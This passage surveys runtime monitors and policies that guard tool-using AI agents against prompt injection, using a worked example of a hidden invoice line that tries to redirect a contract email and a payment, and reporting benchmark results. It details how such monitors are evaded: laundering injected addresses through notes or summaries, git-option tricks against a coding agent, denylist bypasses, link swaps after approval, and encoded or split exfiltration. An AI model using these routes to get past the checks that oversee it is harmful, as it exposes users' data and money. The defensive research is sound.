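FORGE's policies use Datalog, a database language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. Palumbo and colleagues' main example has five rules, shown below with renamed variables. `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and".

```
Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).

HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
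HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).

Deny(x) :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x), HasSecret(x).
```

For call B, the policy engine starts from the facts that *v*₃ is untrusted, *v*₅ is sensitive, and *v*₆ is an external email that depends on both. It then reasons as follows:

1. *v*₃ is untrusted input, so it is tainted.
2. *v*₆ depends on *v*₃, so *v*₆ is tainted.
3. *v*₅ is sensitive input, so it has a secret.
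4. *v*₆ depends on *v*₅, so *v*₆ has a secret.
5. *v*₆ is an external send with both properties, so FORGE denies it.

Two of the rules are recursive, so a label can pass along a chain of any length. If the assistant asked another agent to summarize the contract and then emailed the summary, the email would still depend on the contract through the other agent's messages. Rewording the text doesn't remove this dependency, because the rules use only the edges.

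A graph also represents simultaneous work better than a time-ordered log. Suppose another agent reads a hostile web page while Ana's assistant writes her summary. The log would put the page before the summary, but the graph would link them only if the page could have influenced Ana's assistant through a message or result.

The rules treat each of Ana's emails as a whole. They don't apply to call A, because Ana isn't an external recipient. But they would block a short note telling Bolt that its payment is on the way, even if the note contained nothing from the contract, because the assistant wrote it after reading both documents.

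The graph can also show whether a required check covered the right data. In a test with VS Code's Copilot agent, Palumbo and colleagues required a passing security scan before the agent could publish code. A scan counts for an edit only if it depends on that edit, so a scan run before the edit doesn't satisfy the rule.

### The account number in call C

None of the five rules stops call C if the company classifies payments separately from emails. But call C is also suspect because the account number came from the invoice, where an attacker could have replaced it.

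Palumbo and colleagues' provenance policy, which they wrote for AgentDojo, checks the origin of separate arguments. Its main rule covers sinks, which are calls that send something out. Simplified, it reads:

```
Deny(x) :- IsSink(x), Tainted(x), Destination(x, v), not Anchored(v).

Anchored(v) :- UserRequest(q), Contains(q, v).
Anchored(v) :- KnownDestination(v).
```

A destination is anchored if it appears in the user's request or in a record the company maintains. Untrusted text elsewhere in the conversation no longer blocks the call. Call A can run because Ana's address is in the company's directory. Call B fails because the attacker's address is in neither place.

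This rule searches for matching text, which worked badly for detecting copied material but works well here. If the model rewrites untrusted text, a search for that text misses it and the call goes through. FORGE instead searches for the destination in a trusted source, so if the model has changed the address, FORGE finds no match and denies the call.

Call C fails too, because Ana's request didn't include Bolt's account number. The company can fix this with a supplier register, a list of suppliers and their verified account numbers. The monitor then allows the payment if the register contains the account number from the invoice. Better still, the host could take the number from the register and use the invoice only for the amount.

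The assistant must not be able to write to the register, or a hijacked assistant could add the attacker's account and then pay it. The rule should also check that the account belongs to the supplier being paid. As written above, `KnownDestination` accepts any account in the register, so an invoice altered to show another supplier's number would pass. A person would still need to check the account number before a payment to a new supplier.

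The provenance policy has several further rules:

- If a call has a destination field and the agent leaves it empty, FORGE denies the tainted call, because the main rule has no value to check.
- The user's request must have asked for the kind of effect the call has, such as a deletion or a cancellation. Text from tool results can't supply this consent.
- For most effects, the object the call acts on must come from the user or a company record, a stricter standard that excludes other trusted sources.
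- A web address that isn't anchored can run only if the user asked the agent to browse and the address carries no data from the session.

Some requests identify the object indirectly. If Ana asks the assistant to delete the largest file, the file's name will come from a tool result that lists the files. Every name in that list has the same origin, so provenance can't determine which one is right. FORGE therefore finds the largest file in the list and allows the deletion only if the agent chose the same file.

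This rule still had a gap. After deleting the largest file, the agent could reread the list, where the second-largest file would now come first. A search result containing only the attacker's file would also make that file the largest. FORGE prevents both by denying the deletion if any list in the session shows a different file as the largest.

However, the policy doesn't cover all selection criteria. In one AgentDojo attack, the injected text asks for the most expensive hotel in Paris on dates that match the user's request. The policy allows the booking because the hotel is in the trusted catalogue and no rule enforces the user's price limit.

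The table compares the three levels of detail on Ana's calls.

| Call | One label for the conversation | Labels on values, as in CaMeL | FORGE's rules on arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, summary to Ana | Deny | Allow | Allow |
| B, contract to the address in the invoice | Deny | The plan has no such step | Deny |
| C, payment to the account in the invoice | Deny | Deny if the policy requires a trusted account | Deny unless the register lists the account |
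| D, the repeated payment | Deny | Same as call C | Same as call C |

A monitor can't use provenance to tell the two payments apart, because their data came from the same places. It still needs the execution history to stop call D.

### Endorsement and declassification

The supplier register performs an endorsement, a policy-controlled exception that lets untrusted data influence a protected action. The equivalent exception for secrets is declassification, which lets restricted data reach someone who otherwise couldn't receive it. Without these exceptions, strict labels would block much ordinary office work, since companies pay into accounts whose details suppliers send them and share some contract terms with outsiders.

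An endorsement should cover as little as possible. Confirming Bolt's account number gives the assistant no reason to trust the rest of the invoice, so the hidden line stays untrusted. Confirming the number also doesn't approve the payment. Zhou and Zhang describe a planning system, Prudentia, that keeps permission to trust data separate from approval to act.

Declassification is harder to limit when a model writes the message. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to tell Bolt the delivery date in the contract. A model that has read the whole contract might include the price as well. A quarantined model that can return only a date would limit the release to that value, and a person could approve the exact text.

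Zhou and Zhang give the example of a workflow that asks a source whether a draft has approval for external release and accepts only yes or no. The answer contains very little information, but it determines whether confidential data leave the company. The source therefore needs authority to approve releases, which restricting its answer to one word doesn't provide.

### Evidence and authority

The same distinction applies to recipients. In Zhou and Zhang's directory example, the directory provides evidence for a choice the user has already authorized, but an instruction in a document to copy in somebody else does not extend that authorization.

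*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) makes a related distinction between influence and support. A tool result can affect a decision without justifying it, and a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action that it doesn't justify. An event graph with "may depend" edges records only influence, so a policy also needs rules about which sources can justify which decisions.

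Users can grant this kind of authority in advance. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a workflow allows an agent to follow instructions from a manager's task list, but only within a fixed set of actions. Ana could let the assistant follow Alice's emailed tasks but only by reading files and drafting replies. The assistant would then not be authorized to follow an instruction in the email to make a payment.

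SARA, the monitor in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, builds the distinction between evidence and authority into its design. It keeps three records for each task:

- The user contract, *K*, lists the effects that the user's request permits, the operations and scope for each, and any values the user supplied.
- The action origins, *F*, list actions and argument values that outside text has proposed.
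- The audited history, *H*, lists calls that the monitor allowed and that succeeded, along with their results.

Only *K* grants authority. A component called the Action Probe examines each tool result without the user's goal and checks whether the text alone would prompt a specific tool call. The hidden line in Bolt's invoice would prompt a call to the email tool, so SARA records that tool and the attacker's address in *F*. If the address had appeared only as contact information, SARA would have treated it as ordinary data.

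The Probe doesn't block anything. Once it finds text that proposes an action, SARA gives a full review to every later call that has side effects. It reviews a read only if outside text proposed that tool and the user's request doesn't settle the arguments. A call *c* passes the full review if

Goal(*c*) ∧ Chain(*c*) ∧ Arguments(*c*)

is true. The goal check compares the operation, its target and its scope with *K*. The chain check requires that the files or other objects the call depends on came from earlier successful calls that served the task. The argument check places every argument in one of four classes.

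| Class | Where the value came from | Possible example in Ana's session |
|---|---|---|
| User-bound | The request or the contract *K* | Ana's address in call A |
| History-bound | An earlier successful call that served the task | The invoice's file name, found by a search |
| Safe default | A default that doesn't widen the task | An empty copy field in an email |
| Unsupported | No acceptable source | The attacker's address in call B |

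SARA rejects a call if any of its arguments is unsupported. Call B also fails the goal check, because Ana never asked the assistant to send the contract anywhere.

An attacker might try to make an address appear to come from a more trusted source. The hidden line could tell the assistant to save the address in a file and search for it later, so that the address appears in the result of a successful call. SARA's No-History-Promotion rule prevents this by withholding history-bound support from any argument that matches an entry in *F*. The argument can still pass if the user's request independently supports it.

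That rule handles call C poorly. Invoices ask for payment, so the Probe would probably treat "please pay 900 euros to this account" as proposing an action and record the account number in *F*. The payment would then fail unless Ana's request contained the number. Looking the number up in the supplier register might not help, because SARA treats every tool result as untrusted and counts the lookup as another appearance of the number. If the invoice listed the number in a plain bank details field, the payment might pass, even though the number came from the same outsider.

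SARA also depends on the Probe to detect proposed actions. Until the Probe detects one, calls with side effects skip the full review. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* doesn't assume SARA's judgments are always right and counts any unauthorized call SARA allows as a failure of the defense. In its main tests, attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time.

### Label creep

Labels that combine by the strictest rule can only get stricter, so a long session tends to end with everything labeled untrusted and confidential, a problem called label creep. A new request from Ana doesn't reset the label, because the old text is still in the model's context. FORGE records a user's new message as depending on the last message the user saw, so under the five basic rules Ana's follow-up would also inherit the taint.

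When Palumbo and colleagues ran FIDES's two rules inside FORGE, the agent completed about half as many AgentDojo tasks as it did with their own rules on arguments, with similar security. The comparison didn't include FIDES's hiding of tool results in variables, which should let the full system complete more tasks.

*Language-Based Agent Control* reduces creep by having a subagent with its own label read untrusted pages. After the subagent reads a page, its privileges fall to those of the page's source. It can still call tools within those limits, whereas a quarantined model in the dual-LLM pattern can't call any. The main agent keeps its privileges because it never reads the page. But if it then reads the subagent's answer, it inherits the page's label, so the host has to pass the answer on as a variable or endorse it.

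Fixed clearances avoid creep because they don't depend on what the agent has read. Palumbo and colleagues tested one such policy, based on the Bell–LaPadula model from a 1973 MITRE report. Under it, an agent may read only files at or below its clearance, and may email only people with the same clearance or higher. An agent with top-secret clearance therefore couldn't send even a public notice to a colleague with a lower clearance. Companies would have to run several agents with different clearances or choose an agent's clearance for each task.

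### Missing edges

Extra edges in a graph make the rules on tainted and secret data too strict, while a missing edge can let an attack through. FORGE records only the events that its instrumentation covers, so agent-written code that opens a raw network connection can bypass both the graph and the monitor. A tool that starts several tasks at once may also produce messages that FORGE records too late. FORGE normally delays its decision until the policy engine's copy of the graph includes everything the call may depend on, but it can't wait for unreported events.

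Refused calls can also influence what an agent does next, so Chinaei's monitor records each refusal in its graph and links it to the following call.

A rule that requires a dependency can be wrongly satisfied if the system records one that doesn't exist. FORGE assumes that a model's message depends on everything in its input, so any scan that the Copilot agent starts after an edit appears to depend on that edit. The published rule checks that the scan passed but not which files it examined, so a scan of an unrelated folder could count. A company should make the rule check the scanned files as well.

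### Summaries and stored text

Untrusted text can lose its label when an agent stores it and reads it back. For example, the assistant might copy the attacker's address from the invoice into its notes. If the notes tool labels everything in its folder as trusted, the assistant will read the address the next day as the company's own data. SARA's records wouldn't help either, because SARA clears them at the end of each task. The Probe would have to examine the notes without those records, and an address saved as ordinary contact information might not look like a proposed action.

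A summary creates the same risk within a session. If the host condenses a long conversation and inserts the summary as a trusted instruction, an account number from the invoice will appear to come from the system. The host should instead give the summary the combined label of everything the model read to write it. This is safe, but it brings back label creep, because one untrusted document makes the whole summary untrusted.

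Zhou and Zhang propose linking each claim in a summary to the original evidence and recording which decisions that evidence may influence. If Ana approved sending a report to one person, a summary that says "Ana approved sending the report" leaves out the recipient. A monitor with a link to the original approval could still check who the recipient should be. They present this as a research problem because the links are hard to maintain when a model merges claims from several sources.

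Secrets can also leak through stored text. OpenClaw, a personal assistant framework that Palumbo and colleagues studied, shares one memory across conversations with different people. Health details that a user mentions privately could surface when the user's manager asks about scheduling. The researchers split the assistant into four agents with separate files instead of labeling every entry in the shared memory. FORGE checked each question and answer passed between the agents, which could send questions along only four of the 12 possible routes.

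Some of those checks used a language model to look for private reasons in an answer, such as a medical appointment. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a cleverly worded answer could get past the model. A rule that closes a route entirely doesn't have this weakness, but it also blocks harmless answers.

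## What the call will do

FORGE's rule on destinations applies only to calls that send something out, so the monitor must first identify those calls. The tool's name works well enough for `send_email` and `make_payment`, but many agents also have a shell, a browser or a general web request tool, each of which can read, delete or disclose data under a single name.

### Why names mislead

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes an attack on OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent, using two commands that normally display information. `git show` prints an earlier change to a project, and `git diff` prints the differences between versions. The attacker used a `git show` option that writes the output to a file, and in this way overwrote the project's settings with text naming a program to run. The next ordinary `git diff` ran that program. An allowlist that checks only command names would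 have allowed both commands.

Lists of forbidden commands (denylists) can often be bypassed too. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews ShellSieve, which uses a language model to look for ways around real denylists and tests those bypasses in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 denylists collected from GitHub were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

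For a browser agent, tool names such as "click" and "type" carry almost no information about what a call will do. The same click can open an email on one page and delete it on another.

A tool's behavior can also change while its name and the arguments it accepts stay the same. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a tool begins forwarding data to an outside service. A policy that uses only the name and arguments would give the same verdicts before and after the change.

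### Attributes of an effect

A policy that uses a call's effects needs to describe them in terms that don't depend on a particular tool. Six attributes are useful for most calls, and the table gives their values for Ana's session. Calls C and D share a column because their effects are identical.

| Attribute | A, summary to Ana | B, contract to the address in the invoice | C and D, payments to Bolt |
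|---|---|---|---|
| Resource touched | The summary | The confidential contract | The company's bank account |
| Read or write | Write (sends a message) | Write (sends a message) | Write (moves money) |
| Recipient | Ana | A stranger | Bolt, if the account number is genuine |
| Reversible | No | No | Only if Bolt returns the money |
| Amount | None | None | 900 euros each |
| Result of repeating the call | Ana gets a second copy | The stranger gets a second copy | Bolt gets a second payment |

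These attributes mark call B as a disclosure, and calls C and D as payments that the company can't reverse on its own. Reversibility alone would be a poor test, since Ana's summary can't be unsent either. It does no harm because Ana may read everything in it. The company could therefore combine the attributes in three rules:

1. Deny any call that sends restricted content to someone who may not see it.
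2. Ask Ana before any irreversible call that moves money.
3. Allow other calls that fall within the grant.

Under these rules, call A runs, the monitor denies call B, and Ana has to approve both payments. The two approval prompts would look the same unless the monitor also showed her that an earlier attempt had timed out, information it can get only from the session's history.

Rules like these cover every tool with the same effect. If the company adds another payment tool, the second rule applies to it without editing, as long as someone has recorded that the tool moves money.

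### Classes and annotations

The company that runs the agent can record this itself. Willison (2025) describes MCP Colors, a scheme proposed by Tim Kellogg that gives each tool a color. Red tools expose the agent to untrusted instructions, and blue tools perform critical actions that an attacker must not be able to trigger. The company then avoids mixing the two when it configures the agent.

A color is easy to assign, but it describes the whole tool. Reading Bolt's invoice is red and paying Bolt is blue, so a strict rule against mixing them would block the payment Ana asked for. ToolFence's list of tool effects and Muruaga's action types are more detailed versions of the same idea, and both require someone to classify each tool correctly.

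Otherwise the information can come from the server that offers the tool. The Model Context Protocol lets servers attach hints, called annotations, to each tool. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post explains the four annotations that describe a tool's effects.

| Hint | Question | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Can it make destructive changes? | Yes |
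| `idempotentHint` | Is repeating the same call harmless? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it interact with outside systems? | Yes |

By default, a tool without annotations counts as one that may delete data, repeat its effect if called again and contact outsiders. The blog post suggests using the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A host might automatically approve a read-only tool from a trusted server but ask the user before running a destructive one.

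The November 2025 specification of the Model Context Protocol (2025) requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. The server's owner writes both the tool and its description, and the protocol doesn't check that they match. A dishonest owner could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, and a host that approved read-only tools automatically would run it without asking for approval.

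Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for C# developers, adds that clients should never base a decision about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers. That rules out even using such annotations to make the policy stricter, where a false warning would only make Ana click one more time.

Even accurate hints would leave gaps. They describe a tool, so the email tool has the same four values for call A and call B. None of them gives the recipient or the amount. A bank could also reasonably mark its payment tool as non-destructive, because a transfer adds a record and deletes nothing. A host that asked for approval only on destructive calls would then let the transfer run.

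The blog post discusses several open proposals for more detailed metadata. One is to mark tools that read private data, take in untrusted content or can send data out, and to stop any session from combining all three. A Model Context Protocol interest group is also considering annotations supplied while the agent runs, which could describe a particular call.

### Mapping calls to resources

A more precise approach is to work out the effect of each call from its arguments. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) applies permissions to resources instead of tools. Each permission pairs a resource, such as the calendar for June 2026, with an action, such as read, write or create.

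1. Each application arranges its resources in a tree. A calendar might use years, then months, then days, and a permission for a month covers every day in it.
2. The user grants the agent some permissions.
3. When the agent makes a call, a permission function supplied by the application takes the call and its arguments, and returns the permissions that the call needs.
4. For each action, AC4A subtracts the granted resources from the needed ones. It allows the call only if nothing remains.

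In set notation, the call may run if, for every action it needs,

*Need* ∖ (*Have*₁ ∪ … ∪ *Have*ₙ) = ∅

Sharma and Grossman demonstrate this on a task involving a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. With permission to read June 2026, the agent can look up free days in June but not in July, and it can't add an event on 29 June. It can search flights, but booking one requires a create permission for that flight, and reading the credit card requires another permission. They triggered the forbidden requests by hand, so the demonstration shows that the checks work but doesn't measure how well they stop attacks.

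The same permission applies however the agent reaches a resource. AC4A also covers browser agents, by hiding the parts of a page they have no permission to use. For Ana's company, a permission to pay Bolt would apply to both the payment tool and the bank's website.

However, AC4A relies on each application's permission function and can't check it. If the function reports that a call reads January when it actually reads into February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit. The calendar function in one of the paper's examples shows how easily this could happen, because it still determines the action from words in the operation's name. It recognizes words such as "create" and "update" and treats everything else as a read. Taken literally, it would class an operation called `delete_event` as a read.

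Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these mappings the main practical limitation. AC4A also can't directly express a condition such as "under 200 dollars", and its permissions last until someone removes them. An agent allowed to change one event could later use the same permission to delete a different event on the same day.

### Checking the web request

In an early experiment for *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that blocking a browser agent's tools one by one doesn't work. When they stopped an agent from navigating directly to a site, it searched for the site and clicked on the result. Their system checks the HTTP requests that the browser sends to websites and ignores clicks, because a click that buys or deletes something has to send a request.

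CELLMATE uses an agent sitemap to determine what each request means. In this file, a website's developers match requests to named actions. One entry for Amazon matches requests sent to the order address with the action `PlaceOrder`. Policies then refer to the named actions, for example to allow an order only if it costs at most 50 dollars.

The order request doesn't include the total, so the sitemap also specifies where to find it on the checkout page. If the agent adds items and orders before the page updates, CELLMATE could read the old total and approve 50 dollars for a more expensive cart. CELLMATE therefore slows the agent down so that each action finishes before the next begins, although a full solution needs the website's cooperation. CELLMATE can also count orders, since a cap on each order doesn't limit how many orders the agent places.

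Meng and colleagues tested CELLMATE on GitLab, a website for software projects, with a policy that allowed only reading and writing issues, the site's discussion threads. To represent an agent fully controlled by an attacker, they wrote 12 scripts that directly pursued goals such as deleting a project or adding the attacker's login key. CELLMATE blocked all 12, largely because the chosen goals all required actions that the policy didn't allow. It doesn't examine the content of permitted comments, so a hijacked agent could still have posted a secret in an issue.

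The system also can't interpret WebSockets, continuous connections that many sites use for live updates. If a sitemap omits an action or describes it wrongly, CELLMATE adds no protection for that action.

### Resolving the target first

A request can act on something other than what it names. Suppose a coding agent asks to read `config.txt`, which is a symbolic link (a file that points to another file). If it points to `.env`, where developers often keep passwords, a rule that protects `.env` by name won't block the read.

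Commey's system, ZTAC, works out a call's actual target before deciding whether to allow it. The agent runs in a sandbox that can only send requests to a separate program, the broker. For a request to read a file, the broker does the following.

1. It follows any links to find the actual file, and records the number that identifies this file on the disk.
2. It applies the policy to the actual file. If a person has to approve the request, the prompt says `.env`, even though the agent asked for `config.txt`.
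3. It opens the file one folder at a time, refusing any link along the way.
4. It compares the opened file's number with the recorded one and stops if they differ.

ZTAC also accounts for effects that occur after the session. An agent can write a file that does nothing until a developer's editor opens the project and runs the file as a task, outside the agent's sandbox. ZTAC therefore requires approval before the agent writes files that other programs will run or take instructions from.

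Commey tested ZTAC on 74 scripted attacks, checking whether each attack achieved its goal, for example whether a planted secret had reached another server.

| Protection | Successful attacks, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| None | 74 |
| List of allowed tools | 66 |
| The same list, with a sandbox around each command | 56 |
| ZTAC | 2 |

Two attacks succeeded against ZTAC. Both sent a secret to an address that the policy allowed, one by encoding it and the other by splitting it across two requests. ZTAC blocked 58 of the other attacks and held 14 for a person to review. It completed 43 of 46 legitimate operations, with eight approval prompts, but only four of seven longer workflows.

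Commey wrote both the system and the attacks, which probably favors ZTAC, although ten of the attacks reproduce publicly disclosed incidents. He found eight flaws in his own code, seven of which were further cases of a name that didn't match its object. Anyone adding this kind of check to an existing agent should expect similar mistakes.

### Dry runs

When nobody can tell in advance what a command will do, the host can run it without making its effects permanent. Rashidi describes YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area and keeps snapshots, so a person can see what changed and undo it. Another system in the same review groups an agent's actions into units that either complete or roll back, and its developers report that every rollback in their tests succeeded.

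Running a call on trial and then restoring a snapshot works for files on the agent's own machine. But restoring a snapshot doesn't retrieve a sent email, and a bank transfer can't be run on trial unless the bank offers a test mode. The trial therefore has to run without network access, so it can't show what an outside service would do.

When nobody can inspect a service, Zhou and Zhang suggest combining dry runs with its published interface, tracking of outgoing data, and checks on what it returns.

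### Effect contracts

All of these methods could feed a written description of what a tool does. Zhou and Zhang call this an effect contract. It lists the resources an operation may access, the data it may send, who receives that data and what it may change in other systems. A contract for Ana's email tool might contain three entries:

- It reads the files attached to the message.
- It sends the subject, text and attachments to every address in the "to", "cc" and "bcc" fields.
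- It saves a copy in the sender's mailbox.

Before a call runs, the monitor would fill in the contract with the call's arguments and compare the result with the policy. The monitor may block legitimate work if the contract lists an effect the tool can't produce, and it may miss a leak if the contract omits a real effect. For example, without the "bcc" field in the contract above, the assistant could send Ana her summary and secretly copy in a stranger.

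Contracts also have to change when the tools they describe change. Zhou and Zhang propose comparing a tool's code, documentation and network traffic between versions, and flagging any new disclosure so that someone can decide whether existing grants still cover it. They also describe ETDI, a system in which tool providers sign each version of a tool's definition. A signature would reveal an edited definition, but an outside service could still change its behavior without changing the definition.

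### A permission that grows in translation

A correct policy can still fail if the system loses part of it on the way to the tool. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as

α(ℰ(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

Here *P* is the policy the user approved, and *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. ℰ(*M*(*P*)) contains every effect those controls allow, α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. Every effect the controls allow must therefore be one that the approved policy permits.

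In their example, a user allows an agent to email a summary, *S*, to one person, Alice.

1. The system records the permission correctly, so ⟦*P*⟧ contains a single effect, sending *S* to Alice.
2. The agent needs a credential for the mail service. The system issues one with a general permission to send mail, dropping the recipient and the content.
3. The mail service checks that the credential is genuine and accepts any message to any address. ℰ(*M*(*P*)) now includes sending *S* to Bob.
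4. Translated by α, that effect is "send *S* to Bob", which isn't in ⟦*P*⟧, so the condition fails.

Each component worked correctly. The condition fails as soon as the system issues the credential, even if the agent never writes to Bob.

The system can fix this by putting the recipient and content into the credential, if the mail service can check them. Otherwise, a monitor can hold the credential and forward only messages that match the approved policy. The controls may be stricter than the policy, which blocks some useful work but doesn't grant extra authority.

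Software can check the condition automatically only if the policy and the tool descriptions use a restricted logic such as Datalog and the agent cannot bypass the controls. The translation α must also include every effect that a call might have. For instance, a mailing list's address must count as everyone on the list.

### Changes between the check and the action

Even an accurate description of a call's effect can go out of date before the call runs. In one flaw Commey found in ZTAC, the reviewer approved a request to read `cert.txt`, a link to a harmless test certificate. A script then changed the link to point to `.env`, and the approval still matched because it recorded only the request. In another case, the reviewer approved saving a small correction to a project's history, and the agent added a backdoor before using the approval. ZTAC now ties each approval to the actual file or the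 exact state of the project.

Similar flaws have appeared in products. Rashidi cites one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had accepted the prompt to trust the project.

A September 2026 proposal repeats the check at the last possible moment. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, presents BSC-R, which issues a single-use code when the policy allows a call:

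τ = MACₖ(*a* ‖ π(*z*) ‖ *n*)

In this formula, *a* is the exact action, *z* is the state of the system when the policy allowed it, and π(*z*) is a selection of facts from that state, such as the principal, the delegated scope and the policy version. The number *n* can be used only once, ‖ joins the parts together, and MACₖ is a function that needs the secret key *k*, so the agent can't forge the code.

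A trusted component next to the tool receives the code along with the call. It collects the same facts again and refuses the call if any of them has changed, if someone has revoked the authorization, or if *n* has already been used. Otherwise it marks *n* as used in the same step that carries out the action.

Shu took 10,302 tool calls from AgentDojo runs and used a separate program to simulate changes after each approval. The changes made 4,403 of the calls invalid.

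| What the system checked | Invalid calls it carried out |
|---|---|
| Only the original approval, with no second check | 100% |
| That the action was the same | 60.5% |
| That the authorization was the same | 39.0% |
| Both, as in BSC-R | 0% |

All four versions carried out every valid call. Shu simulated the changes, so these percentages don't indicate how often such changes happen in practice.

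BSC-R doesn't check whether the original approval was sensible. On AgentDojo, adding the final check changed neither the agent's utility (80.6%) nor the attack success rate (1.6%). A company still needs a policy that refuses calls caused by injected instructions, such as call B.

The final check also covers only the facts in π(*z*). On CONTINUITY, a broader set of tests by other researchers, BSC-R carried out invalid actions in 25% of 2,560 attacks, mostly because π(*z*) left out facts such as the data's provenance. CONTINUITY's own defense allowed no invalid actions.

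The choice of facts would also matter for call C. Suppose Ana approves the payment at 10:00 and it waits in a queue. At 10:05, a colleague learns that the account is fraudulent and removes it from the supplier register. The payment request hasn't changed, so the final check would stop it only if π(*z*) included the register entry.

Call D would get through if the policy approved it as a new payment, because it would then have its own code and its own unused *n*. It is also difficult to mark *n* as used in the same step as the transfer when the transfer happens at a bank, outside the company's control.

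## Security and usefulness compared

Any policy that uses tool names can distinguish Ana's emails from her payments. It is harder to distinguish the summary email she wants from the email with the contract for a stranger, or the payment she wants from its repeat. The table shows how each pair appears when a policy uses only one kind of information.

| Information | Calls A and B, the two emails | Calls C and D, the two payments |
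|---|---|---|
| Caller and tool name | Same | Same |
| Arguments | Different recipients | Same |
| User's request, read with the arguments | Ana asked for only one of them | Same |
| Execution history | Same, unless the rule also uses the recipient | Different, if the log includes the attempt that timed out |
| Provenance, one label for the conversation | Same, unless the rule also uses the recipient | Same |
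| Provenance of each argument | The two addresses come from different sources | Same |
| Effects | Only one sends the contract to a stranger | Same |

A policy that uses the tool name, the arguments and the history can therefore handle all four calls. But its recipient rule works because someone knew Ana's address in advance, and nobody had given the monitor Bolt's account number. The table also can't show how much legitimate work each kind of rule blocks. Measuring that requires a benchmark.

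### FORGE's AgentDojo comparison

Palumbo and colleagues ran two policies inside the same monitor, FORGE, making theirs one of the few comparisons to vary the policy while keeping the enforcement software fixed. One policy applies FIDES's rules to a single label for the whole conversation. The other checks the provenance of individual arguments and whether the user asked for the call's effect. They compared both with AgentDojo's tool filter and with no runtime defense.

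The agent was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In every configuration below, the host repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defense included in AgentDojo. The researchers ran five sweeps of each configuration, each with 97 tasks without an attack and 949 attacked runs.

| Configuration | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
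| No runtime defense | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| One label for the conversation | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Provenance of each argument | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

In a sweep of 949 attacks, about 134 succeeded with no runtime defense. The tool filter, which chooses tools from the user's request, cut that to about 29, but the agent completed about 10 fewer of the 97 attack-free tasks. Checking the provenance of arguments cut successful attacks to about nine, and the agent completed about 11 fewer tasks than with the filter. Going from no defense to the filter therefore stopped about 100 attacks, while going from the filter to provenance checks stopped about 20 more for nearly the same loss of tasks. The provenance policy doesn't include the tool filter, so these are differences between whole policies and don't measure the exact value of one input.

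The label on the whole conversation did not measurably improve security over the provenance policy. Its attack success rate was 0.3 points lower, which is within the variation between sweeps, and its utility was 29.3 points lower on both measures.

Whether the extra security is worth the lost work depends on how often attacks occur and how much they cost. Let *q* be the share of sessions that contain an attack and *L* the loss from a successful attack, measured in failed tasks. Using the rates in the table, the provenance policy beats the tool filter when

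*q* × 0.022 × *L* > (1 − *q*) × 0.109 + *q* × 0.057

The left side is the loss from the extra attacks it stops, and the right side is the extra work it blocks. If one session in 100 contains an attack, *L* has to exceed roughly 490 failed tasks. The same calculation comparing the tool filter with no runtime defense gives roughly 93 failed tasks. A leaked contract could easily harm Ana's company more than 490 unsent summaries would, but a bad meeting-room booking would not.

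This calculation probably overstates the utility lost by blocking calls. AgentDojo has no user who can answer a question, so a refused call often ends the task. FORGE's provenance policy refused at least one call in 151 of the 485 attack-free runs, and the agent completed the task in only 36 of those. The other 115 runs are 24% of the total, enough to account for the whole 21-point drop in utility. With one label for the whole conversation, the monitor refused at least one call in 287 attack-free runs, and the agent completed the task in 10 of them. In a real deployment, the monitor could ask Ana about some of the refused calls.

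Repeating the user's request added the least overhead of any measure. Without it, the undefended agent completed 79.0% of attack-free tasks and 25.2% of attacks succeeded. Repetition improved both figures and raised the provenance policy's utility under attack from 49.4% to 63.8%. But it only changes what the model reads, and one in seven attacks still succeeded when it was the only defense.

The provenance policy's utility was slightly higher under attack than without one because the two utility columns average different mixes of tasks. According to *SecOPD* (2026), which tests a training method against injections, 560 of AgentDojo's 949 attacked pairs are in the office workspace. That workspace has only 40 of the 97 user tasks, so a policy that suits office tasks will look better under attack. *SecOPD* also notes that AgentDojo's measures are not mutually exclusive. A run in which the assistant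 sent Ana her summary and also leaked the contract could raise both utility under attack and the attack success rate.

### Attacks that never ran

AgentDojo usually scores an attack by its result, but it scores one Slack attack by the record of attempted calls. The attacker wants the agent to invite a user, Fred, add him to the general channel and then remove him from the workspace. Because Fred is gone at the end, the final state can't show whether the attack happened. AgentDojo therefore counts the attempt as a success even if the monitor blocked every call.

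Palumbo and colleagues added a second score, ASR (Effect). It counts an attack as a failure if the monitor blocked all the calls that served the attacker's goal, and leaves every other result unchanged.

| Policy | Successes scored by AgentDojo, of 4,745 | Slack attempts with every call refused | Successes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label for the conversation | 30 | 18 | 12 (0.3%) |
| Provenance of each argument | 43 | 33 | 10 (0.2%) |

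The remaining successes all came from one travel attack, in which the hidden text gets the agent to recommend the attacker's hotel in its final answer. The agent calls no tool to do this, so a monitor on tool calls can't block it. In Ana's session, a similar attack could give her a summary claiming that Bolt has changed banks, and a rule that checks only the email's recipient would allow it.

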